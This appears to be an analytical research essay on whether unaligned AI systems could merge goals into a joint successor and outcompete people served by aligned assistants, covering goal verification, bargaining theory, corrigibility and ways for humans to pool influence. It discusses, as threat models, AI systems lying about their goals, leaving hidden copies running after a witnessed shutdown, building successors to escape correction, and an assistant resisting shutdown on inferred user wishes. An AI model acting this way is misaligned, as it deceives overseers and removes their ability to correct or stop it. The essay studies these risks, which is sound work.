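AI systems might be able to merge their goals without writing them as formulas. If part of each network scores outcomes, the systems could isolate those parts and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two scores. They would still have to look inside both parts to put the scores on a common scale, and the scoring may be too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. Competition might favour systems with separable goals, since they could join coalitions that others couldn't, but only if they are nearly as capable as other systems, which is unknown.

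The systems could also negotiate a compromise in words and train a successor to pursue it. They would then have their own alignment problem, because they would have to make sure the successor has the goal they intended. In the contest that the unity objection describes, people already have aligned assistants, so they presumably know how to solve this problem too. The unaligned systems' remaining advantage is that they may know exactly which goal to give the successor, while people are still deciding what they want.

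Each party would also have to check the result. Reading another system's weights might reveal little about its goals, much as a brain scan reveals little about a person's. Building the successor together helps because both parties can inspect the training data and the scoring rule instead of relying on each other's descriptions of themselves. But the data and rule don't determine which goal the successor learns, since the same training could produce either an indexical goal or a shared one.

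Joint construction doesn't reveal the original systems' goals, either. An AI could claim to care much more about a large share than it does. It could even change its goal before the negotiation to one that makes it a tougher bargainer, then truthfully reveal the new goal. The other side could check the system's training records, which might catch simple lies, but AI systems will probably get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception.

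Recent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, makes verification a little more feasible. In 2026 experiments on task preferences, Gilg and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes find part of what a model uses to evaluate its options and confirm that it affects the model's choices.

A merger would require much more than those experiments showed. They covered choices between short tasks, in models that had no apparent reason to hide anything, and the findings for one persona carried over only weakly to another. An AI about to give up everything it owns would need to know what its successor will do years later, in untested situations. It would also need to know that the other party hadn't planted a different goal where the inspection wouldn't find it.

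The check could also go out of date, since even a little further training can change a model's attitudes, as it did in Hao and Ho's experiment. If a successor keeps learning after the handover, its builders need to know in advance that further learning will not change its goal, because they will no longer be around to correct it.

Verification may therefore depend on AI systems designed from the start to be easy to inspect. More capable systems may also find methods that human researchers haven't. Interpretability research hasn't yet shown that two neural networks could confirm each other's long-term goals, let alone do so with few resources.

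### Cheating during the handover

A system that can copy itself may be hard to punish. People have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a court or a creditor. An AI could sign an agreement, shut down in front of witnesses and leave a hidden copy running on another server. It could also keep copies of any secrets it gave to the successor.

A hidden copy is less dangerous if it has few resources. Factories, energy and chips are harder to duplicate than software, and the successor would control nearly all that the two parties had owned. The copy would have to rebuild from very little while the successor searched for it.

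Transferring resources gradually also makes open betrayal less attractive. Suppose two systems have 50 units each and hand them to the successor one at a time. If one system backs out after the first exchange, its partner has lost only one unit. After 34 exchanges, the successor has 68 units and each original system has 16, so a system that breaks the agreement faces an opponent with more than four times its resources. This works only if the successor is honest and the parties can see what each of them owns, and a hidden chip factory could matter much more than a hidden copy of a system.

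### If the ability to merge grows gradually

AI systems would probably become able to merge perfectly only gradually. They might first cooperate on single projects, then share some resources, and only later trust a common successor with everything. If so, people could watch power becoming more concentrated, notice harms while they are still small, and restrict the most dangerous kinds of cooperation. But people might also hand over control to AI systems that coordinate only modestly better than people do, long before perfect merging is possible.

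Gradual progress gives people time to respond only if it is also slow and visible. Two companies whose AI systems have secretly agreed on a common goal might look like ordinary business partners. Governments and firms that profit from the cooperation may not want to restrict it. Restrictions could also fall mainly on aligned systems. These may already be at a disadvantage, because a system that people can still correct or shut down is a risky partner to merge with.

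Merging would help AI systems most while they and people are still competing for unclaimed resources. If AI systems learn to merge only after most of those resources have owners, it will help them much less against people. Until they can merge, they might have to rely on contracts or conditional commitments, which systems with different goals can also use.

The size of the gain matters too. Two unaligned systems that each hold 0.5% of the world's resources would hold only 1% after merging. If merging made them a third more effective at turning resources into influence, the same gain as in the two-alloy example, their share would rise once, from 1% to about 1.3%. To threaten everyone else's share, the merged system would have to keep growing faster than its competitors for long enough, or combine with systems that control far more.

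## Why assistants aligned with different people inherit their disagreements

Copies of an unaligned AI that share one goal have no disagreements to settle, and unaligned AIs with different goals may be able to merge. According to premise 3, aligned assistants are worse placed to resolve disagreements because each works for a particular person. Suppose Alice and Bob inherit a house, which Alice wants to sell and Bob wants to live in. Neither assistant has a reason to concede anything its own user wouldn't, and better alignment would only make each assistant represent its user more faithfully.

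Assistants can be easier to deal with than the people they represent. They can stay calm, read the whole will and suggest deals that neither sibling had thought of, such as Bob buying Alice's half over ten years. If Alice cares about Bob, her assistant will give his wishes as much weight as she does. But even if Alice and Bob were both calm and well informed, she would still want a higher price for her half than he would want to pay.

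### Delegation games

Serving a principal well and cooperating well with other agents are separate achievements. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study situations in which each of several people hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then deal with one another. They measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment:** how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
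- **Individual capability:** how well an agent satisfies its own preferences, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment:** how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability:** how far the agents avoid the losses that their selfish incentives would otherwise cause.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that these four measures are independent, meaning that every combination of their values occurs in some game.

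The paper's opening example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beach road is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car and its passenger have exactly the same preferences. A car's payoff is then as follows.

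| This car's route | Other car takes the autobahn | Other car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | 3 | 6 |
| Beach road | 2 | 0 |

Each car gets its passenger a higher payoff by taking the autobahn, whatever the other car does. Both therefore take it, and each passenger gets 3, for a total of 6. If one car took the beach road instead, the total would be 8. The cars could agree to toss a coin for the autobahn, which would raise each passenger's expected payoff to 4. But the car that lost the toss could raise its passenger's payoff from 2 to 3 by taking the autobahn anyway. If both cars were maximizing the total payoff, they would take different roads.

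The loss can be far larger than this. Suppose two assistants each hold half of a discovery. Each principal gets 100 if both assistants share and 1 if both withhold. If only one shares, its principal gets nothing and the other principal gets 101. Whatever the other assistant does, withholding gets an assistant's principal 1 more than sharing, so two perfectly aligned and competent assistants both withhold, and their principals get 1 each instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs.

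They also prove that a loss of this size can occur even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle, shows how. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner's assistant to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower claim, then moves $2 from the owner who claimed more to the owner who claimed less. Both assistants want the lower claim to be high. But if both plan to claim $100, one can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. The other can then do better by claiming $98, and so on down to $2.

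These are results about equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can given what the others do. Agents with some collective capability can do better, and Sourbut and colleagues derive a limit on what the principals lose. If every agent is individually competent and has exactly its principal's payoffs, the limit becomes

average loss ≤ (1 − C) × (W − E),

where C is the agents' collective capability, W is the best possible average payoff and E is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. For the cars, W is 4 and E is 3, so with C at 0.5 the passengers lose at most 0.5 each on average. The agents might achieve a high C through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, and the framework takes no view on which of these they use or how well it works. Premise 3 therefore establishes that there is a conflict to manage, but the size of the loss depends on premise 4, the claim that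 people lack good procedures for managing it.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as each measure rose, but alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Coordinating a population of eighty million is much harder. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, stefan.torges (2021) argued that bargaining between powerful AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning each system isn't enough to address this risk.

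### The cost of private information

Economists can calculate one of the losses exactly in a simple case. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* describes a buyer who knows what an item is worth to her, v, and a seller who knows what giving it up would cost him, c. Neither knows the other's number, and each thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade creates a gain of v − c, so they should trade whenever v is greater than c. If they always did, the average gain per meeting would be 1/6, counting meetings without a trade as zero.

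Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can achieve this if neither party can gain by misreporting its number, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider provides a subsidy.

The buyer has no reason to understate her value if the price she pays doesn't depend on it, so the procedure could charge her the seller's cost, c. It could likewise pay the seller the buyer's value, v. Both would then report honestly and make every worthwhile trade. But somebody would have to supply the missing v − c, which averages 1/6 and uses up the whole gain. Any other procedure that makes every worthwhile trade needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

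Under the best procedure without a subsidy, trades with small gains don't happen. In one version, the buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. A buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 in one equilibrium, and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.60 bids about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.45 asks for 0.55, so they don't trade, although trading would produce a gain of 0.15.

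Let d stand for v − c. Small differences are more common than large ones, and the density of d is 1 − d when d is positive. The average gain from trading only when d is at least 1/4 is therefore

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64.

This is 27/32 of 1/6, or about 84%. A cruder procedure fixes the price at 1/2 in advance and lets either party refuse.

| How the parties deal | Meetings that end in a trade | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
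|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with one goal | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

Two copies of an AI that share a goal can capture the full gain because they can tell each other the cost and the value. Aligned assistants can't match this by being clever, because the theorem covers every procedure, including any an AI might invent, as long as the cost and value stay private and each assistant serves its own side.

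The 84% figure depends on how likely the different values and costs are. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain, and in the worst cases only half. Researchers had previously known only that the guaranteed share lay between 31.7% and 73.6%.

If people turned resources into influence 84% as efficiently as a united AI does, an AI that starts with 1% of resources would end with about 1.2% of influence. Even this increase probably overstates the loss from private information in simple trades, since people can do a lot with their resources without trading with strangers. The loss also shrinks when many buyers and sellers compete, and it disappears if both parties already know that a trade is worthwhile. For example, if the seller's cost is never above 0.4 and the buyer's value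 is never below 0.6, both always gain by trading at a fixed price of 0.5.

But the theorem covers one buyer and one seller who use the best procedure available. A joint project that needs the consent of a hundred people could lose much more, because each of them can hold out for a larger share.

### Values that people haven't worked out

It would also be hard for assistants to merge the way unaligned systems might, because most people don't yet have exact long-run goals to combine.

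Suppose Alice has a claim to a large area of land. She thinks that, after years of thought, she is equally likely to conclude that it should all be wilderness or that it should all be cities. If her assistant has to write down her goal today, it could ask for half of each, but then half the land will go to the wrong use whatever she concludes. If she can wait until she has decided, all of the land can go to the use she chooses.

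The assistant could instead write "whatever Alice decides" into the compromise. The successor's goal would then depend on Alice, and anyone who could manipulate her could change what the successor does. Christiano listed this kind of vulnerability to manipulation as another way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Bob also has to agree to the compromise without knowing what Alice will conclude. He might accept equal weights today and find in twenty years that she wants something he detests.

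The parties would also find it hard to set the weights. The Nash bargaining solution depends on how much each party would gain from a deal, and Alice can't report how strongly she will care about wilderness if she doesn't yet know whether she will care about it at all. But she and Bob can still divide control over the land now and leave decisions about its use for later.

### Corrigibility and merging

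In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai took corrigibility to mean that people can shut down or change an AI and any successors it creates. If this didn't include successors, an AI could escape correction by building a replacement.

Suppose Alice's assistant and an AI whose goal is to make staples plan to build a joint successor. If Alice can still change the successor, she can remove staples from its goal after the handover, so the staple AI will refuse to hand over its resources. If she can't change it, her assistant has put her resources beyond her control.

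Two assistants that are corrigible by different people have a similar problem. If either Alice or Bob can rewrite the successor alone, it will have whatever goal the last person to rewrite it chose. If both must approve changes, Bob can block the correction of any mistake that benefits him.

Joint control is still possible, as in the many companies whose two owners must both approve major decisions. It also fits Dai's claim, which concerned systems that aren't corrigible in the same way. But it brings back much of the burden that merging was supposed to remove, because Alice and Bob would have to keep governing the successor together for as long as it ran.

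Corrigibility also makes an assistant's promises less reliable. If Alice can order her assistant to break a promise, Bob can trust its promises no more than he trusts hers. He needs something that binds Alice herself, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

The better other AI systems can merge, the more people lose by keeping their assistants corrigible. If AI systems can't verify one another's goals, unaligned systems can't merge safely either, so people lose very little by keeping their assistants corrigible.

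### Dai and Christiano on competitiveness

Dai thinks corrigibility makes an assistant less competitive even when it acts alone. In the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing essay, he argued that people make many mistakes by the standard of an ideal strategist, and that an assistant that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than an AI that works out what its user ultimately wants and plans for it directly. In his view, the disadvantage is greater if unaligned systems are ready to exploit every error.

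Christiano replied that a user's short-term wishes can be broader than "start a car company". A user could ask an assistant to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of the company and its profits, or to acquire flexible influence. The assistant could then plan as cleverly as any unaligned system, leaving only the final use of the influence to the user.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much more modest assistants, such as one that schedules an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano assumed the assistants served narrow wishes when arguing that they were safe, but broad ones when arguing that they could compete. Christiano answered that the modest designs were only steps in a training process. The final assistant would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgements about which resources are valuable would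 reflect everything that unaligned systems know.

Christiano also argued that if the user expects other parties' resources to be more useful than the assistant's, the assistant would serve the user better by gathering the same resources as they do. Dai replied that the user is like someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may know that the opponent is building a better position but have no way to respond, except by letting an AI choose every move with the sole aim of winning.

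Christiano turned out to mean what users would want on reflection, not what they happen to say. Dai's new worry was that an assistant following those reflective wishes might resist being shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would want it to keep running. In the term's original sense, a corrigible AI always shuts down when somebody presses its off switch. Christiano said that following reflective wishes is different from being corrigible, and that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even if they wouldn't choose it on reflection.

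Christiano has the stronger argument about gathering resources. A user who asks for flexible influence can let the assistant choose every move and still keep an off switch, much as owners let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. His reply is weaker for merging. An assistant that gathers influence for Alice to use later has to keep it under her control, but a merger partner needs it to be beyond her control. A more dependable off switch therefore makes the assistant safer for Alice but less attractive to such a partner.

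### Assistants that run on one model

The strongest reply to premise 3 is that Alice's assistant and Bob's may be instances of the same model. Millions of people already use the same few models, and the economic reasons for expecting unaligned systems to be copies of one another apply to aligned assistants too.

A shared model could reduce several obstacles to cooperation. The two assistants would probably read a contract the same way, so fewer disputes would come from misunderstanding. Neither would be more capable than the other. Each could predict the other's reasoning fairly well, which might help them cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. If the company that runs the model confirmed that both were unmodified, Bob would also have less reason to fear that Alice's assistant had a hidden goal of its own, though he still wouldn't know what she had told it to do.

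None of this gives the assistants the same ranking of outcomes. The goal "do what my principal wants" is indexical, like "that I keep running". The wording is the same for every instance, but "my principal" refers to Alice for one and Bob for the other.

The instances could unite if they cared about the combined welfare of everyone they served. Alice's instance might then tell Bob's the lowest price she would accept, so that the two could make every worthwhile trade. But this would often cost Alice money, and she could switch to a rival assistant that kept her secrets. She might accept the openness if Bob's assistant had to do the same, but that would be an agreement between her and Bob, which the shared model only made easier to keep.

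In a 2021 exchange with Critch, Christiano wrote that the coordination problem among reasonably aligned AI systems is very similar to the one among humans. He therefore thought that improving coordination among existing people and institutions is generally more valuable than research on training many AI agents together or on using computers to combine people's preferences.

Critch disagreed and thought Christiano might be underestimating technical work. He gave the example of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. They came from a technical insight and had already changed how some people cooperate.

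Christiano's comparison supports premise 3, since people have conflicts of interest. It also suggests that those conflicts need not be crippling, because assistants would start with the firms, contracts and courts people already use.

### Experiments with agents that bargain for people

Companies have begun to test assistants on opposite sides of a deal. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the office messaging system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

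The employees exchanged real goods based on the results of one run in which everyone had Opus. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They haggled even though they were all instances of one model. One agent asked about $75 for an old folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

The employees thought the deals were fair on the whole. But nobody knows how many worthwhile trades the agents missed, and this was a friendly market of colleagues who had volunteered. The agents also knew little about the people they served, and one bought a man the same snowboard he already owned.

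Liang and Xu (2026) set the payoffs in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, so they could measure the losses. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain, before any deduction for delay.

This result can't be compared directly with the 84% in the Myerson–Satterthwaite case, because here only the buyer had private information. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, so they lost between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible gain, depending on how patient the parties were assumed to be. Liang and Xu treat this reduction as a stress test, not as an estimate of the real loss from delay. If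 agents can exchange offers in seconds, an extra round or two may barely reduce a deal's value.

Liang and Xu also had models negotiate against themselves. The buyer's average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Two people who use the same model therefore won't necessarily split the gain equally, and the model can favour buyers as a group, or sellers.

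Imas and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Liang and Xu, provide more direct evidence that agents inherit their principals' differences. They kept the model the same and varied who wrote its instructions, and the results reflected and even amplified the differences between those people. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which agents instructed by 286 people held 182,812 negotiations, and they too identified the strategy in the instructions as a central influence on the results.

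In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews, which their agents passed on.

Users with a better model got better prices in Project Deal. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had agents bargain over consumer goods, the choice of model mattered much more for the seller than for the buyer.

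In Liang and Xu's negotiations, capability mainly affected how much the two parties gained together. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did. The strongest models took more rounds but, before accounting for delay, captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. How the parties split the gain depended more on the models' developers than on capability. The most capable Qwen model did worst as a seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gain.

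When a better model gets its user a better price from another person, influence moves between people, but their combined share of the future stays the same. An unaligned AI could gain influence the same way by bargaining with people who have weaker assistants. Its advantage would come from capability rather than unity, so equally capable assistants would remove it. But people might not realise they needed them. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals about equally fair whether Opus or Haiku had represented them (4.05 and 4.06 out of 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides).

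## Pooling influence without agreeing on values

Two people who disagree about how to spend money can still run a business together if they agree on how to split the profits. Christiano relied on this idea in responding to the ninth way he listed that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If he is right, people can get much of the benefit of a large coalition without resolving their disagreements, and premise 4, that no procedure gives people who disagree comparable gains, is false.

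Christiano suggested five arrangements, which make different demands on the groups that join.

| Arrangement | What each group gives up, and when | What stops a disappointed group from backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with one winner | All its resources, before the draw | It no longer controls what it staked |
| Lottery postponed until people are wiser | Control now, and any claim to the pool if it later loses | A custodian holds the pool until the draw |
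| Equal division | Separate production, for as long as the venture lasts | Leaving forfeits later payments |
| Votes that can overrule some uses | The freedom to use its share in ways that enough others reject | The others can act together against it |
| Delegation to a trusted party | Day-to-day control, from the start | The trusted party holds the assets |

Dai was unsure that such arrangements would work. He pointed out that Hanson considers governance hard, which would count against all of them, and said that he himself was uncertain enough to think either extreme possible.

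### Lottery or equal division

Suppose two groups hold 1 unit of resources each and could produce 2.6 units if they pooled them. In a fair lottery, each has an even chance of getting all 2.6 and otherwise gets nothing. A group that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, expects 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3, which is better than the 1 it has alone. A group whose utility is the square root of its resources needs four times as much to be twice as well off. Its expected utility from the lottery is 0.5 × √2.6, or about 0.81, which is less than the √1 = 1 it gets alone, so it would rather stay apart.

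| Arrangement | Value to a linear group | Value to a square-root group |
|---|---|---|
| Staying apart | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery for everything | 1.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 guaranteed to each, lottery for the rest | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| Equal division | 1.3 | 1.14 |

Guaranteeing each side slightly more than 0.2 units is enough to make the cautious group prefer the lottery to staying apart. A guarantee also makes the result easier to enforce, because millions of people who have lost everything can still strike or revolt, even if they signed away their property before the draw.

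Lotteries become much less attractive to cautious groups as more groups join. Suppose n groups with square-root utility contribute 1 unit each, and pooling turns each unit into g units. The winner gets ng, so the lottery is worth √(ng)/n = √(g/n) to each group. Keeping its own unit is worth 1, so a group gains from the lottery only if g is greater than n. With ten groups, pooling would have to multiply their contributions more than tenfold, while equal division benefits them whenever g is greater than 1.

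However, splitting the proceeds can waste some of them. If it wasted 0.4 of the 2.6 units, each group would get 1.1. The linear group would then prefer the lottery, while the cautious group would still prefer division. Some aims also need a minimum amount. If each group has a project that takes 2 units, equal division gives each group 1.3 and neither can carry out its project, but a lottery lets the winner do so.

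Even then, the groups may have something else to divide. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) imagines two people who could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working on one project together. Each would find joining the other's project slightly worse than working alone on their own. They could take turns if the chance came every week. If it came only once, they could toss a coin, or the person whose project they chose could redirect some donations to a cause the other prefers. In Ord's example, the donations can leave both better off than the coin toss.

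Groups need a lottery mainly when the prize is useful only as a whole and the winner has no good way to compensate the loser. Control of a single institution might be such a prize. Most of what a coalition would produce to gain influence, such as money, chips and energy, is easy to share. Dividing these resources is better than a lottery for cautious groups and no worse for the others.

Even when two groups divide the proceeds equally, one can still steal the other's share. Suppose the joint venture pays out once a year, and a group can steal the other's 1.3 units just before the payment. It then earns 1 unit a year alone instead of 1.3, so its lost income takes more than four years to exceed what it stole. If the venture pays monthly, the group can steal only a twelfth as much, and its lost income exceeds the theft in less than five months.

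Equal shares are also unsuitable when contributions are unequal. If one group brings 3 units and another brings 1, and pooling again adds 30%, they have 5.2 units to divide. Half of that is 2.6, which is less than the larger group started with. Splitting only the gain of 1.2 equally would give them 3.6 and 1.6, so both would have a reason to join.

### Waiting before the draw

Losing a lottery is less serious if the loser also values some of what the winner does. Suppose each group values a unit held by the other at a fraction s of a unit it holds itself, and its utility is the square root of the total weighted this way. If the groups stay apart, each gets √(1 + s). The lottery is worth 0.81 × (1 + √s), which is higher once s reaches about 9%. A cautious group that would refuse the lottery today might therefore accept it if reflection brought the two sides' values only slightly closer together.

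Forethought's August 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* gives some reason to hope for this. It considers partial agreement on ethics, combined with trade and compromise, the most likely way for humanity to reach a near-best future. Waiting also lowers the risk that the winner acts on a moral mistake. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that no human is competent enough to get almost every important moral issue right, and that people should deliberate for a long time before using space for any particular goal. This is a strong objection to an immediate lottery with one winner, because nobody would be left to correct the winner's mistakes.

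But postponing the draw is risky if other people can gather resources in the meantime. *How to make the future better* points out that the solar system's unclaimed resources could give one country or company up to a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. The owner could then outgrow everyone else without a war. The essay suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. That delay would require an agreement that binds outsiders too, and an unaligned AI with a fixed goal would have no reason of its own to wait.

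A coalition member could also grow stronger while it waits. A group that staked half the pool but later controls most of the world's industry may prefer to take the pool rather than accept an even chance of winning it. Dai raised a separate problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. Some very important decisions might have to be made early, and people who gather resources first and decide later would miss their chance to make them.

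### What votes can and cannot settle

Majority voting is a poor way to divide the proceeds. Suppose three groups have 3 units to share. Two of them can vote to take 1.5 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the two 2 units in return for its vote and keep 1. No division is stable, because two groups can always vote to take what the other has. A coalition therefore has to fix its members' shares before it votes on anything else.

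Votes on how to use a shared asset can also cycle. Suppose three groups own a region and rank its possible uses as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wilderness | Cities | Computers |
| B | Cities | Computers | Wilderness |
| C | Computers | Wilderness | Cities |

Two of the three prefer wilderness to cities, two prefer cities to computers, and two prefer computers to wilderness. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three uses. This is a simple case of the parliamentary manoeuvring that Christiano thought people might be unable to copy.

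Better rules don't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that every rule for choosing among three or more options without using chance either gives one voter complete control or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Drawing one ballot at random and following it avoids both problems, since nobody gains by lying on a ballot that might decide everything. But this is the influence lottery again, with the same risks for cautious groups.

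In 2009, Bostrom proposed a "moral parliament" as a way for one person to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and they bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe the winner is chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes. This belief gives the majority a reason to compromise.

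Suppose 60 delegates want a region to be wilderness and 40 want it to be cities. Each side values getting its way at 1, losing at 0 and a mixed plan at 0.8. Under majority rule, the 60 can get 1, so they have no reason to accept the mixed plan. If a lottery decides instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, the sides expect 0.6 and 0.4, so both prefer the mixed plan. Bostrom's trick of having delegates act as if a lottery will decide wouldn't work for real groups, because they would know how their votes worked. They would have to agree to hold a real lottery if the talks failed, and most of its value would come from the compromises it encouraged.

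A majority could still break the rules and expel a minority. Economic models of ruling coalitions suggest that fear of the next expulsion can prevent this. Suppose three groups have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any members with more than half the coalition's total strength can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to help. If a fourth group with a strength of 6 joins, the original three can safely expel it because they will be stable without it. A promise to respect everyone's share that was safe among three groups may therefore become worthless when a fourth joins, unless something besides the members' own strength enforces it.

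Christiano's version of voting is more modest, since it only lets the others overrule some uses of resources. Its effect depends heavily on how many objections are needed to block a plan. Suppose each of 99 groups has an independent 5% chance of objecting to any given plan. Fewer than one plan in a hundred will pass if a single objection is enough to block it. If blocking takes a third of the groups, almost every plan will pass, including some that a few groups find monstrous.

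A majority can also forbid things that do no harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the very best goods might be banned, and compares this to the laws against psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. A veto is safer if the groups agree in advance on a short list of uses it covers, but the list may leave out harms nobody has thought of yet.

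### Trusted parties

Groups that don't want to vote on everything can appoint a trustee to manage the pool. How much they need to trust this person depends on the job. A trustee who only runs a lottery or distributes shares by a formula has to be honest, but one who decides what the resources are for also has to be wise, and could take the pool for personal ends. The groups can reduce this danger by appointing several trustees for fixed terms and releasing the resources in stages, although every safeguard brings back some of the difficulty of governing together.

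AI systems might eventually do this job. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Replying to a comment on it, one of its writers suggested that AI systems might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the problems of dividing up the future, and that people should mostly leave these problems to them. The writer conceded in the same reply that this level of skill may be very hard to achieve and may not come by default. Delegating the choice of values therefore requires an AI that is good at philosophy as well as one that does what its principal wants.

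### Moral trade

Groups can also gain from one another without pooling anything. Ord uses "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the world is better for it, though neither has changed their moral views.

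Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each believes their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other. Each then thinks the two campaign donations together would have the same effect as a single $500 donation to their own side. They should still make the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

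This kind of trade lets human groups recover one of the losses that AI copies with a single goal avoid, since those copies would never fund both sides of a campaign. If human groups spent a fifth of their resources cancelling out one another's efforts, and trade ended all of this waste, their efficiency would rise from 80% to 100%. An AI that started with 1% of resources would then end with 1% of influence instead of about 1.25%.

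Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, which Ord calls a matter of factual trust. They could check on each other and end the deal if either cheats, or each could put down a deposit and lose it if caught cheating. If Paul saves $500 by cheating and Victoria has a 10% chance of finding out, his deposit must be more than $5,000 to deter him.

Victoria also has to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks contract law can't provide it. Paul himself may not know what he would have done. The problem is smallest for deals that last a year or less between people who believe each other, and it would be much worse for deals about how groups will use their influence centuries from now.

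Moral trade between strangers has a short record. During the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes, and a federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched amounts to charity, but it closed before any trades took place. Ord expects large gains from moral trade, though probably not on the scale of ordinary trade. Moral trade seems best treated as a useful supplement to pooling, because it reduces waste between groups but does not give them the advantages of a larger organisation.

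### Proposals to divide the long-run future

Some recent proposals apply equal division to the whole accessible universe. In *AI 2040*, everyone receives sellable tickets to resources in space, and rules forbid slavery and torture everywhere. Each of roughly ten billion people would start with about a ten-billionth of the total.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) objects that the rich could buy up the tickets, so the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrived would become permanent. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies but mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. It also argues that inequality could affect how long people live and not only their luxuries, because the length of life someone can afford might grow almost in proportion to their resources, whereas a bigger house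 soon stops making people happier.

A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, since there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. The Russian example makes this less reassuring, because a seller with no use for a distant galaxy may accept far less than it will eventually be worth.

The critical post would therefore forbid people to sell their shares, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. This would protect people from bad bargains, as the post intends, but it would also prevent many good ones. A strict ban would stop people from staking their shares in a lottery or giving up part of them in a moral trade. They would need a way to use their shares jointly without losing them. A comment on *Splitting the sun equally* suggests that people could commit their portions of the Sun's output to common projects, such as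 a colony at Alpha Centauri. An individual on Earth couldn't do much with one portion anyway.

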